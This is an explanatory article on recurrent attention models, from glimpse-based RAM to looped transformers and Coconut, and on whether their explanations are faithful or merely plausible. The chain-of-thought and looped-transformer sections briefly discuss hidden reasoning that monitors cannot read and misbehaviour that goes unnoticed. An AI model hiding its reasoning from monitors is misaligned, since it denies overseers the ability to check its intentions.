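# Recurrent attention models and the modules that explain their decisions

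## Attention, recurrent state and explanation modules

A recurrent attention model is a neural network that processes its input over several steps. At each step it gives some parts of the input more weight than others and uses the result to update an internal state, a list of numbers carried forward to the next step. After the last step, the model computes a decision from the state, such as the name of the bird in a photograph or the next word of a sentence. An explanation module is any component, inside or outside the model, that produces an account of that decision for a person to read. The account may be a map of the image regions that carried the most weight, a single label or a paragraph of English.

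A reader can easily judge whether an explanation module's account of a decision makes sense, but checking whether it describes the computation that led to the decision is much harder. Recurrent layers are now part of leading language models. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reported that OpenAI had used them in part of its frontier model GPT-6 Astra. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) presents an open-weight model, which anyone can download, that runs its middle layers three times for every token (a word or piece of a word). The repeated passes let a model reason for longer without writing its reasoning down, which leaves people less text to check and more hidden state to interpret.

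### Activations and attention

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. It receives a photograph as a grid of numbers that record the colour at each point. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its parameters, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. Training adjusts the parameters over many examples until the network's decisions are correct. After that the parameters stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. Nobody assigns a meaning to any one activation, and training favours whatever activations lead to correct decisions, regardless of whether a person could understand them.

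An attention mechanism lets a network compute from its input how much weight to give each part of that input. In their survey *Attention Mechanisms in Computer Vision*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2021) write almost every such mechanism as f(g(x), x), where x is the input, g(x) is the set of weights the network derives from it, and f processes the input with those weights. The weights therefore differ from one image to the next.

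Soft attention takes a weighted average of the activations at all locations. Suppose a network divides a photograph of a bird into three patches, which show the bill, the wing and the sand behind, and computes scores of 2, 1 and 0 for them. The softmax function raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives weights that add up to one. The weights are about 0.67 for the bill, 0.24 for the wing and 0.09 for the sand. The network then multiplies each patch's activations by its weight and adds up the products.

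Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, use self-attention, in which each part of the input has its own weights over all the parts. In the notation of Guo and colleagues, three sets of parameters turn the input x into queries Q, keys K and values V. The weights g(x) are softmax(QK), and the output is g(x)V, a weighted average of the values. When a query and a key match well, their score is high and the corresponding value gets a large weight.

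At each step, hard attention selects one small patch of the input, called a glimpse, and does not process the rest. The survey's history of attention in deep-learning vision begins with a network of this kind, the recurrent attention model (RAM) of 2014, which predicts at each step which region to process next. Early attention mechanisms in vision needed recurrent networks, but later ones, including self-attention, did not. Looped transformers, which run the same layers several times for each token, combine attention and recurrence again.

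### What recurrence adds

A recurrent network applies the same computation again and again, each time to the result of the previous round. Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022), in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, write this as two equations for an agent that acts in a simulated world:

mₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ₊₁, mₜ)

πₜ = h(mₜ)

The agent computes its new state m from the newest observation x and the previous state. It then chooses its next action using a policy π that depends only on m. An observation from ten steps ago can therefore affect the current action only through the information about it that remains in the state.

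The steps need not follow the passage of time. In a looped transformer the input stays the same while the layers run again, and the activations that come out of one pass go into the next. Either way, in a recurrent attention model the state also helps to set the attention weights for the following step, so what the model has gathered so far affects what it gathers next. The whole path runs as follows, with a return arrow from state to attention that carries the computation round until the last step:

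**input → attention → state → decision**

The state is the hardest part of this path to interpret. Roy and colleagues aptly describe a network's internal representations as a "private language". Nothing specifies what the number 0.8 at position 212 of a state means, and its meaning may depend on the numbers at many other positions. Repeated updates make interpretation harder because each one mixes new material into old. Suppose a state is a single number that starts at zero, and each update halves it and adds the new input. The inputs 4, 0 and 2 lead to a final state of 3, but so do 0, 2 and 2, so the final state doesn't show which sequence occurred. Real states hold hundreds or thousands of numbers and preserve far more of their history, but they mix old and new material in the same way, and their update rule is learned in training rather than chosen by a person.

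The feedback from the recurrent state to attention makes decisions harder to explain. A detail from the first step may steer attention towards one corner of the image and then fade from the state. The final state would then hold the contents of that corner but little about why the model attended to it. An explanation based only on that state would leave out the detail that directed attention there.

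The state and parameters always provide, in one sense, a perfectly accurate account of the decision. Roy and colleagues point out that the internal representations in ordinary deep learning are faithful by definition, since they cause the output, but are not in terms that mean anything to an outside user. Every explanation module translates these representations into something shorter and more familiar, and the translation can introduce errors.

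### Plausible and faithful explanations

Suppose a bird classifier has learned to rely on wet sand because nearly all the oystercatchers in its training photographs stood on beaches. Given a new photograph of an oystercatcher on a beach, it outputs the right name, and its explanation module adds "because of the red bill". The bird does have a red bill, and a birdwatcher would give the same reason. But the classifier's answer stays the same when the bill is painted yellow in the image and changes when the sand is replaced with grass, which shows that the answer depended on the background.

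*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", from faithfulness, which is how accurately the interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process. The sentence about the bill is plausible but unfaithful. "Because of the wet sand" would be faithful. Many people would find it an absurd reason for naming a bird, but they would learn from it not to trust the classifier in a meadow.

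The mismatch does most harm where someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasons. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible result. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites more recent studies in which people often found a language model's explanation of its own answer persuasive even when the answer was wrong.

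An explanation can help people without being faithful to how the model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights words in a text, supposedly to show which ones influenced the model. In fact, it highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they accept the right answers more often and do better at their task, even though the highlighting is unrelated to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people can't judge faithfulness by inspecting explanations, because anyone able to recognise a faithful one would already understand the model and would not need it. Testing faithfulness therefore requires experiments on the model itself.

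Proponents of this definition acknowledge that it has a weakness, because researchers have no standard account of what a model's "reasoning process" is or of how to compare two of them. For neural networks, the most workable interpretation is causal, meaning that an explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the decision. In the bird example, the sand is the true reason because changing the sand changes the answer.

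Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation is an approximation that loses information, so it will misrepresent what the model does on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers will probably never find strictly faithful explanations, and that they can nearly always find counter-examples but learn little from them. They ask instead how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. For example, the bird classifier might well rely on the bill when the photograph shows the bird against an empty sky. "Because of the red bill" would then be faithful for those photographs but not for ones taken on beaches, and a user would want to know which kind of photograph they had.

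### Four places to take an explanation

The model uses attention weights to compute its state from the input, so they are already available to display over the image as a heat map. Jacovi and Goldberg treat such a map as a claim that some parts of the input were more relevant to the decision than others, and they warn against accepting it merely because the weights come from inside the model. With soft attention, a large weight does not guarantee a large contribution. In the example above, the bill had a weight of 0.67 and the sand 0.09. If a certain activation is 1 at the bill and 20 at the sand, the bill contributes 0.67 to the weighted sum and the sand contributes 1.8. The heat map highlights the bill even though the sand contributes more. Hard attention avoids this problem, since a patch that the model did not take in cannot have contributed to that step. But knowing that the model took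 in a patch containing the bill does not show whether the bill's colour, its shape or the strip of sand at the patch's edge mattered. A recurrent model also produces new weights at every step, so a full account requires a sequence of maps, and averaging them discards their order.

A decoder beside the state is a second trained module that maps the state m to a readable output z, such as a label or a sentence. People supply examples of the outputs they want, and training fits the decoder to them. Roy and colleagues see merit in this method because the output can take almost any form, the method works on large networks, and the original model can run exactly as before. The last advantage is also the method's weakness, because the model's decisions do not pass through the decoder and would be the same without it. The decoder shows that the state contains a piece of information, but not that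 the model uses it. For example, the bird classifier's state may record a red bill, and a decoder may report the bill's colour correctly every time, while the model computes the species from other numbers in the same state.

Training data poses another risk for decoders that write sentences. If people wrote the example explanations, those explanations describe how people recognise birds. A generator trained on them will associate oystercatchers with red bills regardless of what the classifier does. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg say that plausibility is the dominant property of such a generator and that its faithfulness is not guaranteed.

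The designer can instead feed the decoder's output back into the state. Roy and colleagues write the new update rule as mₜ₊₁ = f([xₜ₊₁, zₜ], mₜ), where the brackets mean that the model receives the report z together with the next observation. The report can now affect later decisions, and an experimenter can test whether it does by altering it, for example from "red bill" to "yellow bill". The report's causal faithfulness is the degree to which behaviour changes to match the altered report. Without this feedback, altering the report cannot change behaviour. Even with it, an effect is not guaranteed, because the report z came from the state m and mostly repeats what m already contains. Training may produce an update rule that does not use the report and works from the state directly.

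A language model's written reasoning is one more such place. A chain of thought is text that the model writes before its answer, and each token becomes input for the tokens that follow. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to working out a hard sum on paper: the model writes down an intermediate result and reads it back for the next step. The text thus resembles decoder output that is fed back into the model, except that it comes from the model's ordinary output layers and needs no separate module. Herrewijnen and colleagues count both chains of thought and explanations written after an answer as self-explanations, but an explanation written after the answer cannot have helped produce it.

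A chain of thought may help a model reach its answer, but it may also have no effect or leave out other things that contributed. A model that takes in images might write "the bill is red, so this is an oystercatcher" when sand in the image had already determined its answer before the first word. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend reading these texts for signs that a model intends to misbehave, though they accept that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that the opportunity to monitor models this way may not last. The model runs through all its layers between one written token and the next, and the text shows none of this computation. A looped transformer passes through the same layers several times between tokens, and the text does not show the state that links those passes.

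## How a sequence of glimpses becomes an internal state

Hard attention is the easiest form of recurrent attention to follow from input to state, because each glimpse comes from a known location. *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (Mnih, Heess and colleagues, 2014) introduced the design that later glimpse-based models build on. The design was meant mainly to save computation. A convolutional network, the usual kind of image classifier at the time, slides small filters over the whole picture, so the computation it needs grows with the number of pixels. The paper's Recurrent Attention Model (RAM) takes a fixed number of glimpses however large the picture is.

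### The parts of the Recurrent Attention Model

At each step a sensor receives the image xₜ and a location lₜ₋₁, which the model chose at the previous step. The location is a pair of coordinates, with (0, 0) at the centre of the image and (−1, −1) at its top left corner. The sensor cuts out several square patches centred on this point, each twice as wide as the last, and shrinks them all to the size of the smallest. The resulting glimpse is sharp in the middle and coarse towards the edges, much like human vision. In one set of experiments the patches were 12, 24 and 48 pixels wide, so the sensor passed on 3 × 12 × 12 = 432 numbers from an image of 3,600 pixels.

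The glimpse network turns the glimpse and its location into a list of 256 features:

gₜ = f_g(xₜ, lₜ₋₁)

The glimpse network processes the pixels and the coordinates in separate layers and then adds the results, so gₜ depends on both the patch's contents and its location. Both matter because a vertical stroke could be the whole of a 1 or the right-hand side of a 4, and its position relative to other strokes helps to tell the digits apart.

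The core network combines these features with the previous state:

hₜ = f_h(hₜ₋₁, gₜ)

In the digit experiments, f_h multiplied the old state and the new features by learned weights, added the results and set any negative values to zero. The state h, which corresponds to m in Roy and colleagues' equations, contains 256 numbers whether the model has taken one glimpse or eight.

The state then goes to two more networks. The location network f_l uses hₜ to compute the mean of a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), and the model samples the next location lₜ from it. The researchers fix its spread in advance. The action network f_a turns the state into a probability for each possible label, and in classification tasks the model uses this network only after the last glimpse. Because both networks use the same state, some of its numbers may affect where the model looks next but not which label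 it chooses.

### Training the choice of location

Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which calculates how the loss, a measure of how wrong the output was, would change if each parameter changed slightly, and then moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. This requires an unbroken chain of smooth operations from the parameter to the loss. The sensor breaks that chain. *Near-Optimal Glimpse Sequences for Improved Hard Attention Neural Network Training* (Harvey, Teng and Wood, 2019) explains that cutting out a patch is not a differentiable operation. The location network therefore gets no derivative from the loss to show which way to move the glimpse. It also has no correct locations to copy, because a training image comes with a label such as "7" but no record of where to look.

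Mnih and colleagues therefore used REINFORCE, a rule from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward. The model tries a sequence of glimpses and receives a reward R, which is 1 if the final label is correct and 0 otherwise. Training then raises the probability of the locations in sequences that earned a high reward. The derivation starts from the expected reward, which adds up the reward of every possible sequence s, weighted by its probability under the parameters θ:

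J(θ) = Σₛ p(s; θ) R(s)

The reward of a given sequence is a fixed number, so only its probability varies with θ. The gradient of a logarithm is ∇log p = ∇p / p, which means that ∇p = p ∇log p. Substituting this gives:

∇J = Σₛ p(s; θ) R(s) ∇log p(s; θ) = E[R ∇log p(s; θ)]

The probability of a sequence is a product of the probabilities of the choices in it, so its logarithm is a sum. If π(lₜ | hₜ) is the probability of choosing location lₜ in state hₜ, the part of the gradient that concerns locations is:

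∇J = E[Σₜ R ∇log π(lₜ | hₜ)]

The expression no longer contains the derivative of the cropping operation. It contains only the derivative of log π, which backpropagation can compute, and an average, which the researchers can estimate by running the model several times.

Such estimates are correct on average but vary widely from one run to the next. Mnih and colleagues reduce the variation by replacing R with R − bₜ, where the baseline bₜ is a prediction of the reward from the current state. This doesn't change the average estimate. The location probabilities always add up to one, so the expected value of ∇log π is the gradient of a constant, which is zero, and it remains zero when multiplied by a baseline that doesn't depend on the chosen location.

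Suppose the location network outputs a mean of μ = 0.2 for the horizontal coordinate, the standard deviation is σ = 0.1, and the model samples l = 0.3. For a Gaussian, the derivative of log π with respect to μ is (l − μ)/σ², which here is 0.1/0.01 = 10. If the model then classifies the image correctly, the reward is 1. With a baseline of 0.6, the gradient signal for the mean is 10 × (1 − 0.6) = 4, which pushes the mean up from 0.2 towards 0.3. A wrong answer would earn a reward of 0 and give a signal of 10 × (0 − 0.6) = −6, pushing the mean away from 0.3. The benefit of a baseline is clearest when an image is so easy that the model classifies it correctly from any location. Without a baseline, each update would move the mean towards the sampled location, even though the location made no difference, whereas a baseline of 1 would make the signal zero.

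REINFORCE trains only the location network. The correct label is known during training, so ordinary backpropagation can train the action, core and glimpse networks.

In this kind of training, all the locations in a sequence share one reward, so if five glimpses fall on empty background and the sixth on the digit, a correct answer reinforces all six. Averaging over many images should favour the useful locations, but nothing guarantees that every glimpse in a trained model's path contributed to its answer. The reward also doesn't depend on whether a person would find a location sensible, so if wet sand is the best clue to an oystercatcher, training will steer the glimpses to the sand.

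### Experiments on digits and house numbers

Mnih and colleagues first tested RAM on MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. Each glimpse covered only 8 × 8 pixels, too small an area to contain a whole digit. After a single glimpse at a random location, the model misclassified 42.85% of the test images. A second glimpse, at a location the model chose, reduced the error to 6.27%, and six glimpses reduced it to 1.29%. A simple network that received the whole digit at once had an error of 1.35%, so RAM's internal state had evidently combined the glimpses well enough to replace the full image.

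The researchers then placed the digits at random positions in larger images and, in harder versions, scattered fragments of other digits around them. They compared RAM with a small convolutional network that had roughly as many parameters.

| Task | Convolutional network | RAM, 4 glimpses | RAM, 6 glimpses | RAM, 8 glimpses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted digit, 60 × 60 pixels | 2.31% | 2.29% | 1.86% | 1.84% |
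| Shifted digit with 4 pieces of clutter, 60 × 60 pixels | 7.83% | 7.1% | 5.88% | 5.23% |
| Shifted digit with 8 pieces of clutter, 100 × 100 pixels | 16.51% | 14.95% | 11.58% | 10.83% |

With eight glimpses, RAM made about a fifth fewer errors than the convolutional network on clean images and about a third fewer on cluttered ones. This fits the researchers' explanation that a model can ignore clutter by not directing glimpses at it. However, both networks were small, and the convolutional one had a single layer of filters, so the results are only weak evidence about larger classifiers.

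The location of RAM's first glimpse in these experiments did not depend on the image. In *Multiple Object Recognition with Visual Attention*, Ba, Mnih and Kavukcuoglu (2014) added a low-resolution overview of the whole image to guide the first glimpse. To keep the model from classifying the image from the overview alone, they split the recurrent state into two layers. The lower layer receives the glimpses and supplies the classifier. The upper layer starts from the overview, receives the lower layer's output at each step and supplies the next location. The overview can therefore influence where the glimpses fall but cannot reach the classifier directly. Some information about the overview may still reach the classifier through the coordinates of each glimpse, which also enter the lower layer.

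On pairs of digits against a noisy background, this model had an error rate of 5%, compared with 7% without the overview and 9% for RAM. On photographs of house numbers, two such models combined, one reading forwards and the other backwards, misread 3.9% of the numbers, compared with 3.96% for an 11-layer convolutional network.

### Better training signals

The noise in REINFORCE made glimpse models slow to train. *Learning Wake-Sleep Recurrent Attention Models* (Ba, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2015) added a second network as a teacher during training. The teacher receives the correct label as well as the attention network's state, and proposes glimpses that should lead to that label. The method adapts the wake-sleep algorithm, an older way of training two networks together.

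Training gives each sampled sequence of glimpses a a weight proportional to

p(a | image) × p(y | a, image) / q(a | y, image)

The first factor is the attention network's probability of choosing the sequence, and the second is the probability it then assigns to the correct label y. Dividing by q, the probability that the teacher proposed the sequence, corrects for the teacher proposing some sequences more often than others. Suppose two sequences are equally likely under both networks, but one leads to a probability of 0.02 for the correct label and the other to 0.78. Their weights, scaled to sum to one, are 0.025 and 0.975, so nearly all of the update comes from the sequence that included the relevant part of the image. The previous method weighted all sampled sequences equally.

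On digits of varying size and position, the wake-sleep model had an error of 1.62% after four glimpses, compared with 1.81% for the previous method. Without the teacher its error was 1.85%, so the improvement depended on the teacher. Removing the baselines but keeping the teacher raised the error more, to 2.59%. On image captioning, wake-sleep training was faster, but the captions scored about the same.

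Harvey and colleagues instead calculated good glimpse locations in advance. They treated each glimpse as an experiment and looked for the one expected to leave the least uncertainty about the label. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is 1 bit when two labels are equally likely and about 0.47 bits when the odds are 90 to 10. If the task is to tell whether a person is smiling, a glimpse of the background would leave the entropy at 1 bit, while a glimpse of the mouth might reduce it to 0.47.

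The calculation depends on what an unseen patch might contain. Harvey and colleagues therefore searched 1.5 million computer-generated images for ones that matched the glimpses so far. They used a separate classifier to estimate how uncertain the label would be after each possible next glimpse. They did this for 600 images per task and trained the location network to reproduce the results, using REINFORCE for the remaining images.

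Across 40 yes-or-no questions about photographs of faces, this cut the average number of training steps from 24,000 to 3,500. Accuracy barely changed, from 86.7% for RAM to 87.1%, but the glimpse paths were very different. RAM's first glimpse went to the same place in every image because the model had no information yet, and its later glimpses were spread almost evenly over the picture. The new model's later glimpses fell on the features of the face. A person shown both sets of paths would probably accept only the second as an explanation, even though the two models were about equally accurate.

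A test on 200 bird species showed more directly that locations that seem sensible to a person are not always the most useful for training. Harvey and colleagues wrote a glimpse sequence by hand that visited the beak, eye, forehead, belly and feet, but a model trained with it reached only 52.0% accuracy. Training with the calculated sequences gave 55.4%. A version of RAM that was first trained on informative locations, but had no sequences to copy, did best with 56.3%, although it took far longer to reach that accuracy.

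### Soft attention and image captions

Soft attention avoids the training problem because a weighted average changes smoothly with its weights. In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) built both kinds of attention into a captioning model, which makes the difference easy to isolate. A convolutional network first converts the whole image into a vector aᵢ for each location i. Before each word, a small network computes a score for every location from aᵢ and the previous state hₜ₋₁, and a softmax turns the scores into weights αₜᵢ. Because the state depends on the words written so far, those words affect which part of the image gets the most weight next.

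The hard version draws one location at random, using the weights as probabilities, and passes on its vector alone. Xu and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE. The soft version passes on the average:

zₜ = Σᵢ αₜᵢ aᵢ

A recurrent network combines zₜ with the previous word and the previous state to produce hₜ, and the model computes the next word from all of these. The soft version passes on an average equal to the expected value of what the hard version passes on. Every step in the soft version is differentiable, so backpropagation can train the entire model.

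Xu and colleagues displayed the attention weights for each word as a bright area on the image, to visualise what the model "sees". The maps often highlighted the object that the word named. They also gave some intuition about mistakes, such as a caption about a woman holding a clock. Researchers have since disputed whether attention weights explain a model's output at all. The model's design also limits what the maps can show. Its initial state comes from an average over all locations, so even the hard-attention version begins with information about the whole image that no map displays.

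The soft version also multiplies zₜ by a number βₜ between 0 and 1, which the model computes from its previous state. If βₜ is 0.05, the image contributes a twentieth of what it would at full strength, and the next word may depend almost entirely on the words before it. The weights still add up to one, so the map looks just as bright. A training penalty also pushes the weights at each location to add up to about one over the whole caption. Xu and colleagues found that this penalty improved the captions, but it means a region may receive weight for one word partly because it received little for other words.

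### AdaptiveNN

Most early glimpse models were small and worked on simple images. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception*, applied the approach to modern image classifiers. Their system, AdaptiveNN, starts with a glance at a shrunken copy of the whole image. It then processes sharp patches one at a time and updates its state by a rule of the same form as RAM's:

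sₜ = Ψ(sₜ₋₁, f_rep(lₜ))

Here lₜ stands for the patch itself, f_rep is a large network that extracts the patch's features, and Ψ adds those features to the state. In the image classifiers, the state is a grid that follows the layout of the image, and each feature can alter only nearby grid positions. A researcher can therefore tell which part of the state a glimpse changed, which is impossible with RAM's single list of numbers.

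A policy network chooses the next location, as in RAM. A value network V predicts how much the model would gain from further glimpses, and the model stops when V(sₜ) is at or below a threshold. This prediction is also the baseline during training. Each glimpse receives a reward for the reduction in loss that follows it, so training can distinguish useful glimpses from useless ones better than with a single reward at the end.

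On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, AdaptiveNN matched the 81.6% accuracy of a standard transformer with less than a fifth of the computation. On road scenes with small traffic signs, it matched a convolutional network with 1/28 of the computation. Wang and colleagues also compared it with RAM and the two-layer model of Ba, Mnih and Kavukcuoglu on finding particular digits in images that contained six to ten. AdaptiveNN found exactly the right digits in about 90% of images, while the older models generally did so in no more than about 20%.

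Wang and colleagues call interpretability a main advantage of AdaptiveNN, based on where its glimpses fall. When it classified birds, its glimpses tended to fall on beaks. They also trained it to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays using only a yes-or-no label for each image, and its glimpses closely matched the cloudy areas that radiologists had marked. In another test, 39 people tried to tell AdaptiveNN's glimpse locations from those of human viewers and did no better than chance.

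These tests mostly measure plausibility. The last one directly measures whether people find the glimpses human-like, and a model could pass it while computing its answers from something else. In AdaptiveNN, the opening glance is an obvious candidate because it feeds the same state that produces the label. Ba, Mnih and Kavukcuoglu had split their model's state to prevent this. An AdaptiveNN diagnosis could rest partly on some coarse property of the whole X-ray, even if every glimpse landed on diseased tissue.

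Wang and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier on the glimpses without the glance. The learned locations gave higher accuracy than random ones or ones taken from a common heat-map method. The glimpses therefore contain useful information, but the experiment does not show how much the full model relies on them when it also has the glance.

The stopping rule offers a better explanation, but only of why the model stops. AdaptiveNN is built to stop when V falls to a threshold, so if it stops after two glimpses, that is the reason. V also correlated with human ratings of how hard an image was to classify, with coefficients between 0.54 and 0.80. It remains unknown what in the state made V fall.

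### What the glimpse path leaves out

The wake-sleep paper by Ba and colleagues gives the usual argument for glimpse paths, that people can learn "what signals the algorithm is using by seeing where it is looking". This is partly right for RAM. The complete sequence of glimpses is a full record of the evidence, because anyone with the patches, their coordinates and the model's parameters can recompute the final state exactly, and from it the label. Harvey and colleagues expected that this might lead people to trust such models more, and left it to future research whether this level of interpretability justifies that trust.

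A drawing of the path usually marks only the centre of each glimpse, so it contains less than the full record. RAM's largest test images were 100 pixels wide, and the outermost patch was 96. A glimpse near the centre therefore took in almost the whole image at low resolution.

Querido, Sardinha and Melo (2023) found in *Learning to Perceive in Deep Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that this coarse surround can matter a great deal. They adapted RAM to play video games, with one recurrent state for choosing moves and another for choosing glimpses. In the tennis-like game Pong, the model did as well as a comparable one that received the whole screen. It kept its glimpses slightly above the middle of the screen and picked up the positions of the paddles from the coarse outer patches. The researchers thought a human player would have watched the ball and their own paddle. A drawing of the model's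 glimpse path would not show that it used information about either, although it could hardly have played without that information.

Their results for Space Invaders show the opposite problem. The glimpses stayed on the lowest rows of invaders, which a player needs to shoot first, and the researchers judged this close to what a person would do. But the choice of location made little measurable difference to the score. The trained model averaged 544 and a model that took its glimpses at random averaged 467, a difference well within the variation between training runs. In Pong, random glimpses had led to almost total defeat. In a third game, a car race, the glimpses spread out into a pattern that Querido and colleagues could not explain.

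The path of a model's glimpses can cover the right objects without showing what the model took from them or why it looked there. Ba and colleagues trained their two-layer model to add two handwritten digits and found that its glimpses went back and forth between them. The state may have lost the first digit by the time the model reached the second, so the model had to read the first again. Or the state may have kept the first digit throughout, and the return visit added nothing. The path would be the same either way. A researcher could distinguish the two cases by replacing the first digit with a different one just before the model returns to it and checking whether the sum changes.

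## Models that attend repeatedly before answering

Some recurrent models receive the whole input at the start and attend to it several times before giving one answer, whereas a glimpse model takes in new pixels at each step.

### The MAC network

Hudson and Manning (2018), in *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning*, built a network of this kind to answer questions about pictures. They tested it on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes of blocks, spheres and cylinders. The questions often identify one object by its position relative to another, so they take several steps to answer.

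The MAC network (short for memory, attention and composition) first converts the picture into a 14 × 14 grid of vectors, with one vector kⱼ for each region j. A recurrent network converts the question into a vector wₛ for each word s and a vector q for the whole question. The MAC network then runs the same three units at every step, for 12 steps in most of the experiments. It carries forward a control state c, which represents the part of the question that matters at the current step, and a memory m, which holds the result so far.

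The control unit gives each word a score that depends on q, the number of the step and the previous control state. A softmax turns the scores into weights aᵢₛ, and the new control state is the weighted average of the word vectors:

cᵢ = Σₛ aᵢₛ wₛ

The read unit decides which regions of the picture get the most weight. It multiplies each region's vector by the memory, number by number, to measure how the region relates to the previous result. It also keeps the region's own vector, so a region that has nothing to do with the previous result can still score highly, as some counting questions require. It then compares this combination with the control state, and a second softmax produces a weight bᵢⱼ for every region:

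rᵢ = Σⱼ bᵢⱼ kⱼ

The write unit merges the retrieved information with the old memory, using learned weights W and constants u:

mᵢ = W[rᵢ, mᵢ₋₁] + u

After the last step, a small classifier computes the answer from the final memory and q.

Hudson and Manning trace one question through a three-step network. The question is about a purple cylinder, which it identifies only by its relation to a sphere in front of a tiny blue block. At the first step, the control unit gives most weight to the words "tiny blue block", the read unit gives most weight to the block in the picture, and the write unit stores the block's features in memory. At the second step, the control unit selects "the sphere in front". Those words don't mention the block, but its features are in memory, so the read unit can find the right sphere, which is cyan. At the third step, the same process leads from the cyan sphere to the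 purple cylinder.

The network answered 98.9% of CLEVR questions correctly, compared with 97.7% for the best earlier model. Its advantage was much larger with a tenth of the training data, where it reached 85.5% and the other leading models reached 49.0% to 54.9%. Overall accuracy fell by 18.5% when Hudson and Manning gave every step the complete question instead of using attention over its words.

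Each step yields two maps, one over the words and one over the picture, and Hudson and Manning regard them as a view of the model's reasoning. In their examples, the maps move from object to object in the order the question requires. But the control unit receives nothing from the picture, so the word maps for a given question are the same whatever the picture contains. *Learning Dynamics of Attention* (2019) notes that the released code leaves out the previous control state, so its word maps depend on even less. Each word's vector also comes from a recurrent network that has processed the entire question, so the vector for "sphere" may carry information about the block. The final classifier receives q directly, so the question can also influence the answer by a path that neither map shows.

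### Looped transformers

An ordinary transformer also attends many times before it produces a token, since every layer includes attention. But each layer has its own parameters and runs once, whereas a looped transformer reuses some of its layers.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters, which they named Huginn. Its opening layers P convert the input tokens x into vectors e. A shared block R then updates a state s, starting from random numbers, and the closing layers C convert the last state into a probability for each possible next token:

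e = P(x)

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, …, r

p = C(sᵣ)

The state contains 5,280 numbers for every token. At the start of each pass, a learned matrix combines the state with e, and the result goes through the block's four transformer layers. These layers compute their queries, keys and values from the current state, so a token may attend to one earlier word on the first pass and a different one on the fifth, even though the text and parameters stay the same.

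Huginn has two opening layers, four shared layers and two closing layers. With r passes through the shared block, a token goes through 2 + 4r + 2 layers. The effective depth is 8 with one pass and 132 with 32 passes, which is deeper than the largest ordinary transformers. The additional passes add no parameters.

*How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) distinguishes looping the whole stack of layers from looping only a group of middle layers, the approach Huginn uses. In either case, a model can run all the looped layers in order and then start again, or repeat each layer several times before moving on to the next.

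A model may not use a loop built into its architecture. In Geiping and colleagues' first large training run, the state soon became the same for every token in a text. In the second, the model learned early on to ignore the incoming state, and its predictions were as good after one pass as after 32. It would have been plausible but wrong to explain its decisions as the result of 32 rounds of reasoning. Only the third run, with different normalisation (the rescaling of activations between layers) and a lower learning rate, produced a model whose predictions improved with more passes.

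### How many times to loop

Geiping and colleagues wanted a model that would work with any number of passes, so they drew that number, r, at random during training. The average was about 32, with most draws lower and a few much higher. To limit memory use, they backpropagated through only the last eight passes.

A user of the trained model can set r by hand or let a stopping rule set it for each token. The rule that Geiping and colleagues tried stops when the next-token probabilities from two successive passes differ by less than a small threshold. On a conversation test, the model scored 5.56 with this rule and 5.63 without it. The model needed 3.5 more passes on average for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics, so the number of passes did not simply follow how hard people find a subject.

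A model can also learn when to stop. Raschka describes a design in which a trained router gives each token one, two or more passes, so easy tokens leave the loop early. Other models always run the same number of passes.

Extra passes take time because each one needs the result of the one before. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) calculates that looping a stack of layers R times multiplies the delay by R. In a standard implementation, it also multiplies the memory for stored keys and values by R, because the model keeps a separate set from every pass. Huginn can save some of this memory by keeping only four sets and overwriting them in turn, which did not lower its conversation score when Geiping and colleagues tested it.

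### Feeding the final state back as input

Coconut, a method from 2024, also lets a language model reason without writing, but its recurrence runs along the sequence of tokens. Normally a language model uses its final hidden state to compute probabilities for the next token, picks one token, and takes that token's vector as its next input. The choice discards most of what the state contained. Coconut omits the choice and places the final hidden state itself in the next position:

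input at position t + 1 = final state at position t

*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) describes how Coconut trains a model to reason without writing out its steps. Training replaces the written reasoning steps with unwritten positions in stages, and it corrects the model only on its final answer.

A looped transformer updates a token's state several times in place, so the sequence stays the same length. Coconut adds a position for every step and runs the whole network once for each. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) therefore groups Coconut with methods that compute by generating tokens, whose context grows as they reason. Fan and colleagues note that Coconut keeps the main drawback of a chain of thought, that each step must wait for the previous one, while giving up the readable text. They add that no earlier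 method of this general kind matched written reasoning on mathematics in models above a billion parameters.

The two forms of recurrence also differ in how much written reasoning a reader can see. Coconut replaces written steps with hidden ones, whereas a looped transformer can still write out a chain of thought. Raschka stresses that reusing layers does not by itself suppress that text, though it may change what the model needs to write.

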